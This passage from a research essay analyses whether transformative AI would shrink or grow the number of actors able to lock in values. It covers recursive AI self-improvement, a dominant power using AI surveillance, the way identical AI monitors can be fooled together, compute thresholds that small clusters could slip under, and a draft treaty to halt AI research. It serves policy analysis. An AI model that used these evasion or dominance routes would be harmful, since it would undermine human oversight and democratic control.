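Past terrorist attacks give a rough idea of how rarely small groups cause enormous harm. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports that deaths from terrorist attacks follow a power law. For biological and chemical weapons, an attack that kills ten times as many people is about a third as likely. If this pattern continued to the largest scales, about 14 in a million attacks would kill more than five billion people. If there were one attack a year, and an attack that large had a 10% chance of leading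 to extinction, the yearly risk of extinction would be 1.4 in a million, or 0.014% over a century.

That figure is low enough to allow a fairly long deliberation, but it is extrapolated from attackers who were mostly incompetent and poorly equipped, and the paper itself calls the method naive. The rate of past attacks depended on how many people wanted to kill on that scale and how many of them could. If AI and cheaper laboratories remove the limit on ability, the old rate will no longer predict the new one, and the first additional attacks will come from people who were already willing but unable.

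## Why the number could shrink after transformative AI

So far, anyone who can afford the means to end a deliberation period has been free to acquire them. Transformative AI might change that. If one actor gets far enough ahead, it could keep dangerous technology from everybody else, and the number of able actors would then fall even while the technology kept getting cheaper. The argument has four premises:

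1. AI that automates AI research widens the leader's advantage.
2. The leader turns that advantage into economic or military superiority.
3. It then blocks its rivals, because watching them has become cheap.
4. The number of able actors therefore falls to one or a few.

### How automated research could widen a lead

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine better than people at every such task could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) describe three feedback loops that could drive it. AI can improve AI software, design better chips and, with robots, build more chip factories. They expect the software loop to start first, because the work is entirely virtual and a new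 frontier model takes only about three months to train. New kinds of chip take many months to produce in large numbers, and new factories take years.

Whether progress speeds up depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort doubles. Suppose that AI does all the research, and that doubling the efficiency of the software lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. In the simplest model, each doubling of efficiency then takes

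2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If *r* is above 1, the doublings get faster and faster, and if it is below 1, they slow down. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.2 for software, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They put the chance that the software loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50%.

With *r* at 1.2, each doubling takes 11% less time than the last. The table assumes that the first doubling takes three months, and that two rivals with as many chips as the leader follow the same path, one a month behind and the other three months behind.

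| Leader's gain in efficiency | Months since the start | Lead over rival one month behind | Lead over rival three months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3 | 1.3-fold | 2-fold |
| 1,000-fold | 19 | 1.9-fold | 6-fold |
| 1 million-fold | 25 | 6.5-fold | 86-fold |
| 1 billion-fold | 27 | 100-fold | 8,200-fold |

If progress were steady, the rival three months behind would always have half the leader's efficiency. Here the rival's disadvantage grows because the leader's efficiency doubles more and more times in the same three months. If *r* were 0.8, the leader would need six years for a thousandfold gain, and its lead over that rival would shrink to 15%.

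The last row is probably too extreme. Efficiency would be doubling every three days by then, which is hard to reconcile with training runs that take months. Fine-tuning a finished model is much quicker, but Davidson and colleagues expect improvements from fine-tuning to run into diminishing returns eventually.

Large gains in efficiency also produce only a few steps in capability. In recent years, each step from one GPT generation to the next, such as from GPT-3 to GPT-4, has taken about a thousandfold increase in effective compute. An 86-fold lead is about two thirds of a step. Davidson and colleagues estimate that software could improve about a trillionfold, or four such steps, before it reaches physical limits.

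### Evidence from 2026

AI companies have started to automate their own research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, estimates that the company's model Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports results from CORE-Bench, a test in which a model is given the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the findings. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later.

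If 26% of the research work took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. For a tenfold speed-up, AI would have to do 90% of the work or make the people doing the rest much faster.

The measured speed-up is larger than 1.35. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that a team from the evaluation group METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on the method, and falls to 1.4-fold when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the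 next year.

This is good evidence that AI has begun to speed up AI research, but not that Anthropic is pulling away from its competitors. If Anthropic alone had doubled its pace, it would gain a year of progress at the old rate on its rivals every year. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement) reports that OpenAI has been describing much the same acceleration. The lead grows only if the leader automates sooner or better than the others, or if *r* is above 1 and a similar delay leaves the followers further and further behind.

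Leaks could also keep the lead small. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it did so to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". A rival that stole the leader's weights would gain much more than it could from that evidence, and could erase an 86-fold software lead in one day. But it would still have only its own chips. If the leader had three times as many, it could run three times as many AI researchers and start to pull ahead again.

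Secrecy makes the leader's progress harder to judge from outside. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at released models could reasonably have concluded that the pace of progress had hardly changed. The acceleration became clear only with data from models Anthropic was using internally.

### The kind of explosion matters

Even if automated research does speed up AI progress, it won't necessarily concentrate power. Davidson and colleagues distinguish three kinds of intelligence explosion according to how many of the loops they need:

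| Kind | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for growth in effective compute | Who would probably control it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software only | about 50% | 10¹²-fold | Owners of today's chips and the best algorithms, mostly in the United States |
| Software and chip design | about 75% | 10¹⁸-fold | The same owners, with influence for Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands |
| Software, chip design and chip production | about 90% | 10²³-fold, or 10³²-fold with all the Sun's energy | Many countries, including China and the Gulf states |

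The probabilities leave out regulation and conflict, either of which could slow things down.

Power would be most concentrated in an intelligence explosion that needs only software, because the leading company wouldn't need anyone else to cooperate. If the explosion also needs factories, mines and power stations, the leader depends on whoever has them. Countries that can build quickly, such as China and Saudi Arabia, would have an advantage, though they don't have the best software today.

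The number of actors able to lock in values might therefore fall and then rise again. Davidson and colleagues describe a "bumpy" scenario in which software improves about a thousandfold very quickly, then stalls until new chips and factories are built. The leader would be far ahead for a while, but if its improvement had nearly stopped, rivals would have time to catch up in software before anyone built the industry needed for the next stage. A leader that expected this would have a strong reason to use its advantage before losing it.

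### Outgrowing everyone else

The leader could become dominant peacefully if its economy grew much faster than the others. If it started with a quarter of world output and grew 30% a year while everybody else grew 3%, it would have half of world output after about five years, 77% after ten and 97% after twenty. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, written for Forethought, MacAskill says he thinks that even if no small group seizes power, one country or alliance will probably become far stronger than all the others.

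Growth at this rate would soon run short of land and energy on Earth, but it could continue in space. Davidson and colleagues estimate that chip production could grow about 100,000-fold using energy captured on Earth, and another billionfold using all of the Sun's output. An actor that could keep the others out of space would therefore have a lasting advantage, however well its rivals used Earth's resources.

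If the machines that a country launched could build more machines from material in space, the country could turn a lead in launches into a lead in everything else. The United States is currently in the best position to do this, because SpaceX may soon give it the 99% share of launch capacity that *ForeWord* expects. If the United States launched 99 such machines for every one that the rest of the world launched, and all of them multiplied at the same rate, the ratio would still be 99 to 1 when they ran out of material. A rival could get a larger share only if its machines multiplied faster or started earlier, or if it took material from the leader by force.

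But no such machines exist yet. Until they do, the leader has to launch every factory from Earth, and it is unclear whether that would make its economy grow faster or slower. SpaceX's share of launches could also shrink before the technology is ready, especially if other countries think their future depends on it.

Rivals also have time to react. In the example with 30% growth, all the other countries combined are stronger than the leader for the first five years. If they understood what was happening, they could sabotage its data centres, cut off its chip supply or threaten war. Their position would worsen every year they waited, so they would have a reason to act early. *Against racing to AGI* gives this as one reason to doubt that a decisive lead would be easy to establish.

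The objection that other countries would unite to stop the leader is strongest when the leader's growth is visible, as with a huge building programme in space. It is weaker against explosive progress in AI software inside existing data centres, which might be over in two years. The other countries would have to notice it, agree on what it meant and act together, and large alliances rarely manage all of that so quickly. Some members would probably also prefer a deal with the leader to a war.

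### Watching everyone else

Once an institution is dominant, it has to prevent anyone from becoming a threat again. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that it could do so, partly because its own AI systems would do all the essential work. A government today needs millions of people to grow food, run power stations and serve in the army, so a general strike can bring it down. An institution staffed by loyal AI would lose nothing essential if everybody else stopped working. Its opponents could harm it only by taking action against it, which surveillance can detect.

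The watchers would look for dangerous weapons, strong rivals and unauthorised launches. A rival army would be easy to find. The institution would be hard to destroy, even with powerful weapons, because it could keep copies of everything important all over the world. It would need to stop launches only until it controlled all the resources within reach. It probably wouldn't need to censor ideas either, since public opinion wouldn't affect an army of loyal machines.

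The cost would depend on how many people the institution watches and on the price of computing. At the 2022 price of $10 an hour, an AI guard costs about $88,000 a year. One guard for each of eight billion people would cost $700 trillion a year, about six times the world's annual output. *AGI and Lock-in* reports that the price of computing has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. After ten years, guarding everybody would take roughly all of the world's output at the slower rate and about 2% at the faster rate.

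An institution could save most of that by watching only people with dangerous skills. Watching the 1.5 million genetics authors Sotos counted would cost about $130 billion a year even at 2022 prices, much less than the United States spends on its armed forces. But cheap AI could give the same skills to people who have never written a paper, so the list of people to watch would have to grow every year.

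The watchers would also have to be very accurate. In the earlier example with 500 actors, they could let through only about one attempt in 4,700. Three independent watchers that each miss 5% of attempts would together miss one in 8,000. But if the watchers are copies of one AI model, an attempt that fools one of them may fool all three.

AI systems outside the institution are harder to guard against than people, because a guard may not understand what a much more capable AI is doing or why. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that the institution might have to stay at the forefront of AI, possibly by prohibiting systems better than its own. An institution set up to catch dangerous people would then have permanent control over AI as a whole.

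### Where attack is easier than defence

The paper's main doubt about this concerns cybersecurity. If power is centralised, a single hack may cause worldwide problems that it couldn't cause in a world with many separate systems. A clear example would be a dominant institution that runs its army, police and power stations on copies of the same AI.

Cheap AI could eventually favor defenders, even though attackers need only one weakness and defenders have to fix all of them. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue that which side gains more depends on how much both invest. In their models of invasions and software attacks, growing investment helps attackers at first and defenders later. For instance, an army too small to cover its border leaves gaps for an invader, but a large enough army can cover all of it.

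A simplified version of the software case shows how this works. Suppose that a program has 20 flaws, and that attacker and defender each find any given flaw with probability *q*. The defender fixes what it finds, so the attacker gets in if it finds at least one flaw that the defender has missed. The chance of that is

1 − (1 − q(1 − q))²⁰

When the attacker and defender each find 1% of the software's flaws, the attacker gets in 18% of the time. When each finds half, the attacker almost always gets in. When each finds 99%, the chance falls back to 18%, and at 99.9% it is 2%. A dominant institution could spend far more than any attacker, so it should do better still. Software security could therefore get worse for some years as AI improves and then become very good.

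Biology may not follow this pattern, because finding a weakness in the human immune system doesn't fix the weakness. The defender has to make a vaccine or protective equipment and get it to billions of people, while the attacker needs only a single release. In fields like this, more investment on both sides could keep favoring the attacker, and the institution would have to rely on catching attackers before they act.

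The balance of attack and defence also determines whether the leader can disarm other states. If defence is easy, small groups can't hurt the leader, but the leader can't overpower a well-armed rival, so several states remain able to act. If attack is easy, the leader can disarm its rivals, but small groups can hurt the leader too. The number of actors able to lock in values falls to one only if the leader can attack successfully and nobody else can. A very large lead could make this possible, but a small one probably couldn't.

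### The enforcer as a possible defector

If the leader succeeds, whether deliberation can happen depends on what it does next. It has AI that carries out its wishes, no rivals, and surveillance of everyone who might object, which is nearly everything that global value lock-in requires. The number of actors able to lock in values has fallen because one of them has gained dominance over the others.

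One actor able to lock in values is safer than several equally trustworthy ones if nobody can stop any of them. A single actor can have a 0.1% chance of defecting each year and still keep the risk over a century under 10%. With five actors, each one's yearly chance could be no more than 0.02% for the same total risk. But several actors can stop each other. If the other four would defeat 80% of attempts, five actors with a 0.1% yearly chance each are no more dangerous than one.

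The one actor may also be less trustworthy than average. In the same Forethought essay, MacAskill gives several reasons to expect a powerful group to entrench itself. Whatever people value, power helps them protect it. Giving up power can even seem immoral to them, since a fascist regime might take over later. If technology lets rulers live indefinitely, they also have selfish reasons to hold on, and AI advisers could tell them how. Past rulers entrenched their values with much weaker tools. Between 1209 and 1229, Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 people, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe.

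The enforcer might not intend this at the start. Very fast technological progress could bring cheap biological weapons, and widespread surveillance would be a reasonable precaution against them. MacAskill expects people in power to build surveillance systems partly for that reason. They could then lock in their values gradually, extending their power in steps that each look small.

One way out, in principle, would be an enforcer whose only task is to stop anyone from ending the deliberation. *AGI and Lock-in* lists a ban on weapons of mass destruction and a rule that civilisation must make its decisions democratically among the goals that an AI-run institution could preserve. It also points out that an institution can prevent revolutions and still let people change its policies by voting. But MacAskill warns that even a few minimal moral norms could gradually lead to much more complete lock-in.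 Somebody also has to decide what counts as ending the deliberation, and whoever decides has a great deal of influence over the result.

### One power, a coalition or a balance

After transformative AI, one power could dominate, a coalition of states could share control of the enforcement system, or several powers could remain strong enough to resist one another. The number of actors that must refrain from locking in values is different in each case, and for a coalition it depends on the voting rule.

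Suppose that there are five major powers, and that in any decade each has an independent 10% chance of wanting to lock in its values:

| Arrangement | Who has to hold back | Chance of lock-in per decade |
|---|---|---|
| One dominant power | That power | 10% |
| Coalition in which all five must agree to act | Any one of the five | 0.001% |
| Coalition in which a majority can act | Any three of the five | 0.9% |
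| Balance in which each can act alone | All five | 41% |

The unanimous coalition looks far better than the alternatives, but its figure depends heavily on the assumption that members decide independently. Allies tend to share values, so a proposal that appeals to one may appeal to all five. If the five always agreed, the chance of lock-in would be 10%, the same as for a single power. A coalition therefore protects deliberation best when its members disagree, but such a coalition is also the hardest to set up.

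If any member of the coalition kept the means to act alone, the case would belong in the balance row instead. All five members would have to put their military AI under joint control, and each would need to check that the others' systems obeyed the joint rules. MacAskill's AI-enforced treaties would need the same kind of inspection, which nobody can yet do reliably. Smaller states outside the coalition would have to trust it without having a vote.

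The figure for the five-power balance is too pessimistic for dominance acts, because four powers would resist an attempt by the fifth. The figure does hold for fixed-threshold acts such as launching a self-replicating probe, which any of the five could complete before the others reacted. Each power also has to police its own territory. A small group would look for the country with the weakest controls, so strong controls in the other four would not be enough.

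A single dominant power looks like one actor from outside, but a state or company consists of people. If its AI obeys one leader, avoiding lock-in depends on the restraint of that leader and of anyone able to capture the system through a coup or a secret loyalty. If the AI needs approval from a legislature, a court and an elected government before any irreversible step, the power works more like a coalition. A dominant democracy with such safeguards could therefore be safer than a balance of five dictatorships. However, no outsider could stop a dominant power from changing its own rules.

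## Why the number could grow while deliberation lasts

Suppose no power becomes dominant, and the states and companies able to lock in values agree to hold back while humanity deliberates. If technology keeps getting cheaper, other actors will reach the same capabilities later, and some of them won't have agreed to hold back. A fixed limit on the compute anyone may use to train a model could help at first, because large training runs need thousands of specialised chips that inspectors can find. But the limit would gradually stop working, because better algorithms keep reducing the compute that a dangerous model needs.

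### How a compute limit loses its force

Suppose that AI good enough for a fixed-threshold act takes 10²⁶ operations to train, about as many as the largest runs of 2025, and that governments ban runs of that size. At the 2.8-fold yearly improvement that Gundlach and colleagues assume in *Meek Models*, the same capability takes only 10²¹ operations after

ln(10²⁶ / 10²¹) / ln 2.8 ≈ 11 years

If progress is half as fast on a logarithmic scale, which is 1.67-fold a year, this takes 22 years. The estimates of algorithmic progress vary so much that the answer could also be much shorter:

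| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Years from 10²⁶ to 10²¹ operations |
|---|---|
| 60-fold (MIRI's estimate for catch-up progress) | 3 |
| 10-fold (Ho's guess) | 5 |
| 2.8-fold | 11 |
| 1.9-fold (small training runs) | 18 |
| 1.67-fold | 22 |

Sixteen H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need 200 years to perform 10²⁶ operations but less than 18 hours to perform 10²¹. A single H100 could do the smaller run in 12 days. Inspectors would then have to look for individual chips instead of data centres.

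Governments could keep lowering the limit, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that they would then have to monitor more and more of the world's compute. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) suggests further measures, such as limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters and asking internet providers to look for training runs spread over many small sites. Barnett thinks control through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a dangerous model.

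A reflection meant to last centuries would take longer than any of the periods in the table. Slowing algorithmic progress would lengthen those periods in proportion. If a ban on research stopped 90% of that progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, 11 years would become 112. A deliberation of 1,000 years would need a ban that stopped about 99%.

### Where the fall might stop

The compute needed can't keep falling at these rates for long, because a century of yearly 2.8-fold gains would shrink a run of 10²⁶ operations to less than one. The question is whether the fall will stop while a dangerous model still needs a data centre.

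The human brain gives some idea of what is possible. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) compared four methods of estimating the brain's computing power and consulted more than 30 experts. In a summary for Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that published the report, Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ operations per second are more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance. One H100 can perform about that many operations per second.

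That estimate is for running a mind, while a training limit depends on the computation needed to produce one. A brain doing 10¹⁵ operations per second performs about 10²⁴ in 30 years. If an algorithm could learn as efficiently as a person does, training human-level AI would take about 10²⁴ operations, which sixteen H100s could do in two years. At the 2.8-fold rate, the fall from 10²⁶ would reach 10²⁴ after four and a half years.

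The actual requirement could be lower than this, since evolution may not have found the most efficient way to learn, or higher, because evolution did some of the work before any individual brain started learning.

Steven Byrnes, who researches how the brain learns, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that human-level AI requires far less compute than today's data centres suggest. He thinks that the cortex runs more or less one learning algorithm throughout, and that this algorithm has to be fairly simple because the design of the whole brain fits into the genome. Yet people with this one design invented farming, computers and rockets. Byrnes concludes that there is a simple and very powerful way of learning that current language models don't use, and that somebody may find it suddenly. One gaming graphics card might then be enough to run human-level AI, and even to train it from scratch.

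In an earlier post, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes gave a 75% probability that a single gaming PC could run human-level AI. One objection in the comments is that the brain uses larger and sparser circuits than language models do, and graphics chips may run such circuits inefficiently.

The argument from the genome gives good reason to think such an algorithm exists, but little indication of when anyone will find it. Neuroscientists have studied the cortex for a long time without working out how it learns. Several alternatives to the Transformer now perform about as well but not much better, which may mean most gains come from scale. An actor planning for the next ten years could reasonably give Byrnes's scenario a low probability. But if people keep looking over several centuries of deliberation, somebody seems quite likely to find the algorithm.

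The strongest argument that large-scale compute will stay necessary comes from the history of language models. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, estimates that perhaps 99% of past reductions in the compute needed came from inventions that help mainly in large training runs, above all the Transformer. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, found that three inventions that help at any scale together reduced the compute needed for small models by up to 3.5-fold. A cap on the size of training runs would therefore stop people from using the most valuable improvements, and might stop them from discovering new ones.

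The second effect seems weak so far. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the compute researchers used to develop each of 36 inventions behind two leading open models. About half would have been possible with no more than eight H100s, or with no more operations than it took to train GPT-2. The experiments in the original Transformer paper used about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on one machine with eight graphics chips, although the Transformer's largest benefits appeared only at larger scale.

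These figures leave out failed experiments and everything that closed laboratories kept secret. The compute used to develop new inventions was also growing about 2.5-fold a year, so a cap might slow discovery more in the future. A strict cap would probably slow algorithmic progress to less than 2.8-fold a year, but it wouldn't stop it.

### A treaty that also stops research

The most detailed plan for dealing with this is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants to prevent superintelligence until it is safe to build. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress for as long as necessary, possibly decades. Its main limits are:

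| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Needs approval, and may use only techniques on an approved list |
| Training with less than 10²² operations | Free |
| Further training of existing models with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Owning a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents | Allowed only at declared sites that inspectors monitor |

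Sixteen H100s reach 10²² operations in about a week, so small unmonitored clusters could do unrestricted training, but they would need two years to reach the upper limit of 10²⁴. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already passed that limit. Scher and colleagues set it low partly as a buffer against better algorithms, but if algorithms improve 2.8-fold a year, the buffer between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ would last only four and a half years.

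The treaty therefore also restricts research into more efficient ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to spread training over many unmonitored sites, and better AI chips or methods of making them. Inspectors would follow each new chip from the factory to a declared data centre, and the coalition could limit how many chips the world makes each year. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, so Scher and colleagues expect this part to be relatively easy.

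Research is harder to monitor. The draft proposes interviews with researchers, auditors inside high-risk organisations, and protection and asylum for whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, perhaps a few hundred of them critical. But about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. The scheme works best if only the smallest of these groups can make important discoveries. The draft acknowledges that a few people with ordinary hardware might develop a different kind of AI without anyone noticing.

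AI that does research itself would be a more serious problem, because interviews with scientists would not detect it. Barnett argues that governments would then have to monitor how people run models as well as how they train them. The draft permits people to keep running existing models because in August 2025 they didn't seem good enough to advance AI research substantially. That assessment is now doubtful, given Anthropic's estimate that a year later Claude led about a quarter of the company's research and development.

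The draft limits unmonitored clusters to 1.28 terabytes of memory, which happens to be too little for the largest open models. Kimi K3's files, for example, take up 1.4 terabytes, though a compressed version of the model could fit.

### States that refuse to join

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for a halt in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and discuss holdouts in an online supplement, *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*. They think no government would want to race if it understood that superintelligence would kill everyone, including its own leaders, and they point out that even North Korea has never used its nuclear weapons. A government that didn't understand this would still face a coalition that treated any attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to its members' lives. If warnings and pressure failed, the coalition might have to use military force.

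The draft treaty lets members sabotage, seize or destroy AI hardware as a last resort. There are precedents for this, such as the United States' strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

Shared fear is a good reason to expect restraint as long as nobody can control superintelligence. It becomes a much weaker reason if researchers solve the alignment problem during the deliberation, because a defector could then hope to win rather than die with everyone else. Other forms of lock-in, such as launching a self-replicating probe, aren't suicidal. The threat of force would still deter some defectors, but it works better against states than against small groups.

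Yudkowsky and Soares are also encouraged that humanity has managed nuclear weapons for eighty years, and say that another eighty years without superintelligence "might well be enough". That might be enough time for work on alignment, but it would be only the start of a reflection lasting centuries. The treaty's commentary notes that four states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, one of them a former member, acquired nuclear weapons anyway, and that nobody can be allowed to build superintelligence even once.

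### How much of the growth is a choice

The number of actors able to lock in values depends partly on what governments allow. In the earlier example, which started with 20 actors able to pay and an exponent α of ½, costs that fell 3.9-fold a year raised the number to about 600 in five years. If a treaty halted progress in both algorithms and chips on the first day, the number would stay near 20.

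The number of actors able to lock in values would still rise slowly under a freeze, because actors get richer. If budgets grew 3% a year, they would be 19 times as large after a century, and the number able to pay would rise from 20 to about 88. Theft and secret research would add more actors. A freeze can thus greatly slow the growth, even if it doesn't stop it.

But a freeze can do little to reduce the number once it has grown. Barnett classifies algorithmic progress and the release of dangerous models as almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can make the world forget a method or prove that every copy of a model is gone. In the example, governments that wait five years would be left with 600 able actors instead of 20. Barnett recommends acting early because nobody knows in advance which discovery will make a limit unenforceable.

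Acting early has drawbacks. Scher and colleagues list lost benefits from more capable AI, losses for industry and financial markets, leaks of sensitive information to inspectors, the end of America's lead, and some risk of authoritarian abuse. Their proposed treaty would allow existing models and narrow systems for tasks such as medical diagnosis, but not general-purpose successors that might cure more diseases. People who died during a long freeze would never get those cures.

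The draft's "restrictions on research" would limit freedom more than the phrase may suggest, because they forbid members to fund, host, supervise, teach or publish prohibited research. One precedent is the American law that makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment somebody thinks of it. The courts never settled whether this law is constitutional, because the government dropped its case against *The Progressive* over its article on the hydrogen bomb. AI research overlaps with much more of ordinary science and business than bomb design does.

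Scher and colleagues reply that freedom would suffer more without a treaty, because they expect that between one and ten people would then control the first superintelligence. They also argue that if research continues, governments would eventually have to monitor ordinary people's computers, which would be morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. The second argument is more persuasive for a deliberation period, because restricting a few thousand specialists now could spare billions of people from surveillance later, provided the restrictions work.

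Ending the freeze could be difficult too. Under the draft, every member of an executive council must agree to changes, and at first the only members are the United States and China. Either government could therefore keep the restrictions in place long after most people wanted them gone.

### New technologies and new ways to defect

Other scientific research would continue even under a perfect freeze on AI. The draft encourages AI for drug discovery, materials science and robotics, because these applications don't lead towards superintelligence. But they could still make further fixed-threshold acts possible. For example, a robot that can build most of its own parts would be very useful to industry and also a step towards a replicator.

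Automated science would make such discoveries come faster. They would also spread sooner, since AI that can invent a process can often make it cheaper and explain it to others. Small groups might be able to do what only a few governments could do ten or twenty years earlier.

Scher and colleagues mention biological weapons, advanced nanotechnology and new methods of psychological manipulation as possible dangers. They think it overwhelmingly likely that advanced AI would lead to at least one catastrophic technology that is too difficult to defend against. They give examples but no estimate of how often such technologies appear, so their confidence seems too high. But even small risks add up over many technologies. If each major new technology has an independent 5% chance of giving small groups a way to end the deliberation, the chance that at least one does is 40% after ten technologies and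 92% after fifty.

This weakens the hope that AI could make deliberation safe by making it short. If AI speeds up moral reflection and science a hundredfold, five years of deliberation bring as many new technologies as 500 years at the old pace. A short deliberation is safer only if AI speeds up reflection more than it speeds up dangerous discoveries, or if humanity chooses to delay some research.

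Holding science back might make the reflection worse. In the comments on Wei Dai's post *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Ord says that the long reflection should include learning what science can achieve and what trade-offs the different paths involve. For instance, people who don't know whether digital minds can suffer would find it hard to decide how many to create.

Dai wants to give humanity a long time to correct its flaws, such as being bad at philosophy and not realising it. Unlike Ord in *The Precipice*, Dai doubts that humanity can secure itself first and reflect afterwards, because flawed people might end the reflection early out of overconfidence. If Dai is right, the people who decide which research is too dangerous will have the same flaws the deliberation is supposed to correct.

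### Whether enforcement can keep pace

The main counterargument is that detection and defence get cheaper too. States that want to preserve the deliberation would probably have most of the world's compute between them, so they could run far more AI for surveillance and defence than any small group could for an attack. Growth in the number of actors able to attempt lock-in wouldn't matter much if nearly all of them failed.

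For that to work, the share of attempts that go unnoticed has to fall at least as fast as the number of attempts rises. In the earlier example, enforcers facing 500 actors could miss only about one attempt in 4,700, or one in 47,000 with 5,000 actors. Cheaper AI may well make this possible, but only if additional searching keeps finding more of the attempts.

Enforcement also requires something that inspectors can detect. According to Scher and colleagues, data centres with 100,000 chips are hard to hide and inspectors could probably find ones with 10,000, but it is unclear whether they could find ones with 1,000, and finding ones with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. Better algorithms would make small clusters as dangerous as large ones used to be. Physical acts may remain easier to detect. Better software doesn't reduce the energy that a space probe needs, so enforcers could watch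 for unusual power stations and launch sites. A biological attack, though, might never need anything larger than an ordinary laboratory.

Enforcers also need enough time to respond. Under the draft treaty, a state has 24 hours to admit inspectors after the council calls for an inspection, and sixteen H100s could finish a run of 10²¹ operations before the inspectors arrived. AI may also help attackers for some time before defenders catch up, as Scher and colleagues expect for critical computer systems, so a deliberation has to last through delays in both enforcement and defence.

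Finally, enforcers have to recognise a dangerous technology before small groups can afford it, and they can't do that by watching only for known threats. Some group would have to keep studying the research that everyone else had given up, and it might well be the first to discover a new way of ending the deliberation. The other members would have to trust that group not to use it, or give several rivals access to its work, which would again increase the number of actors able to lock in values.
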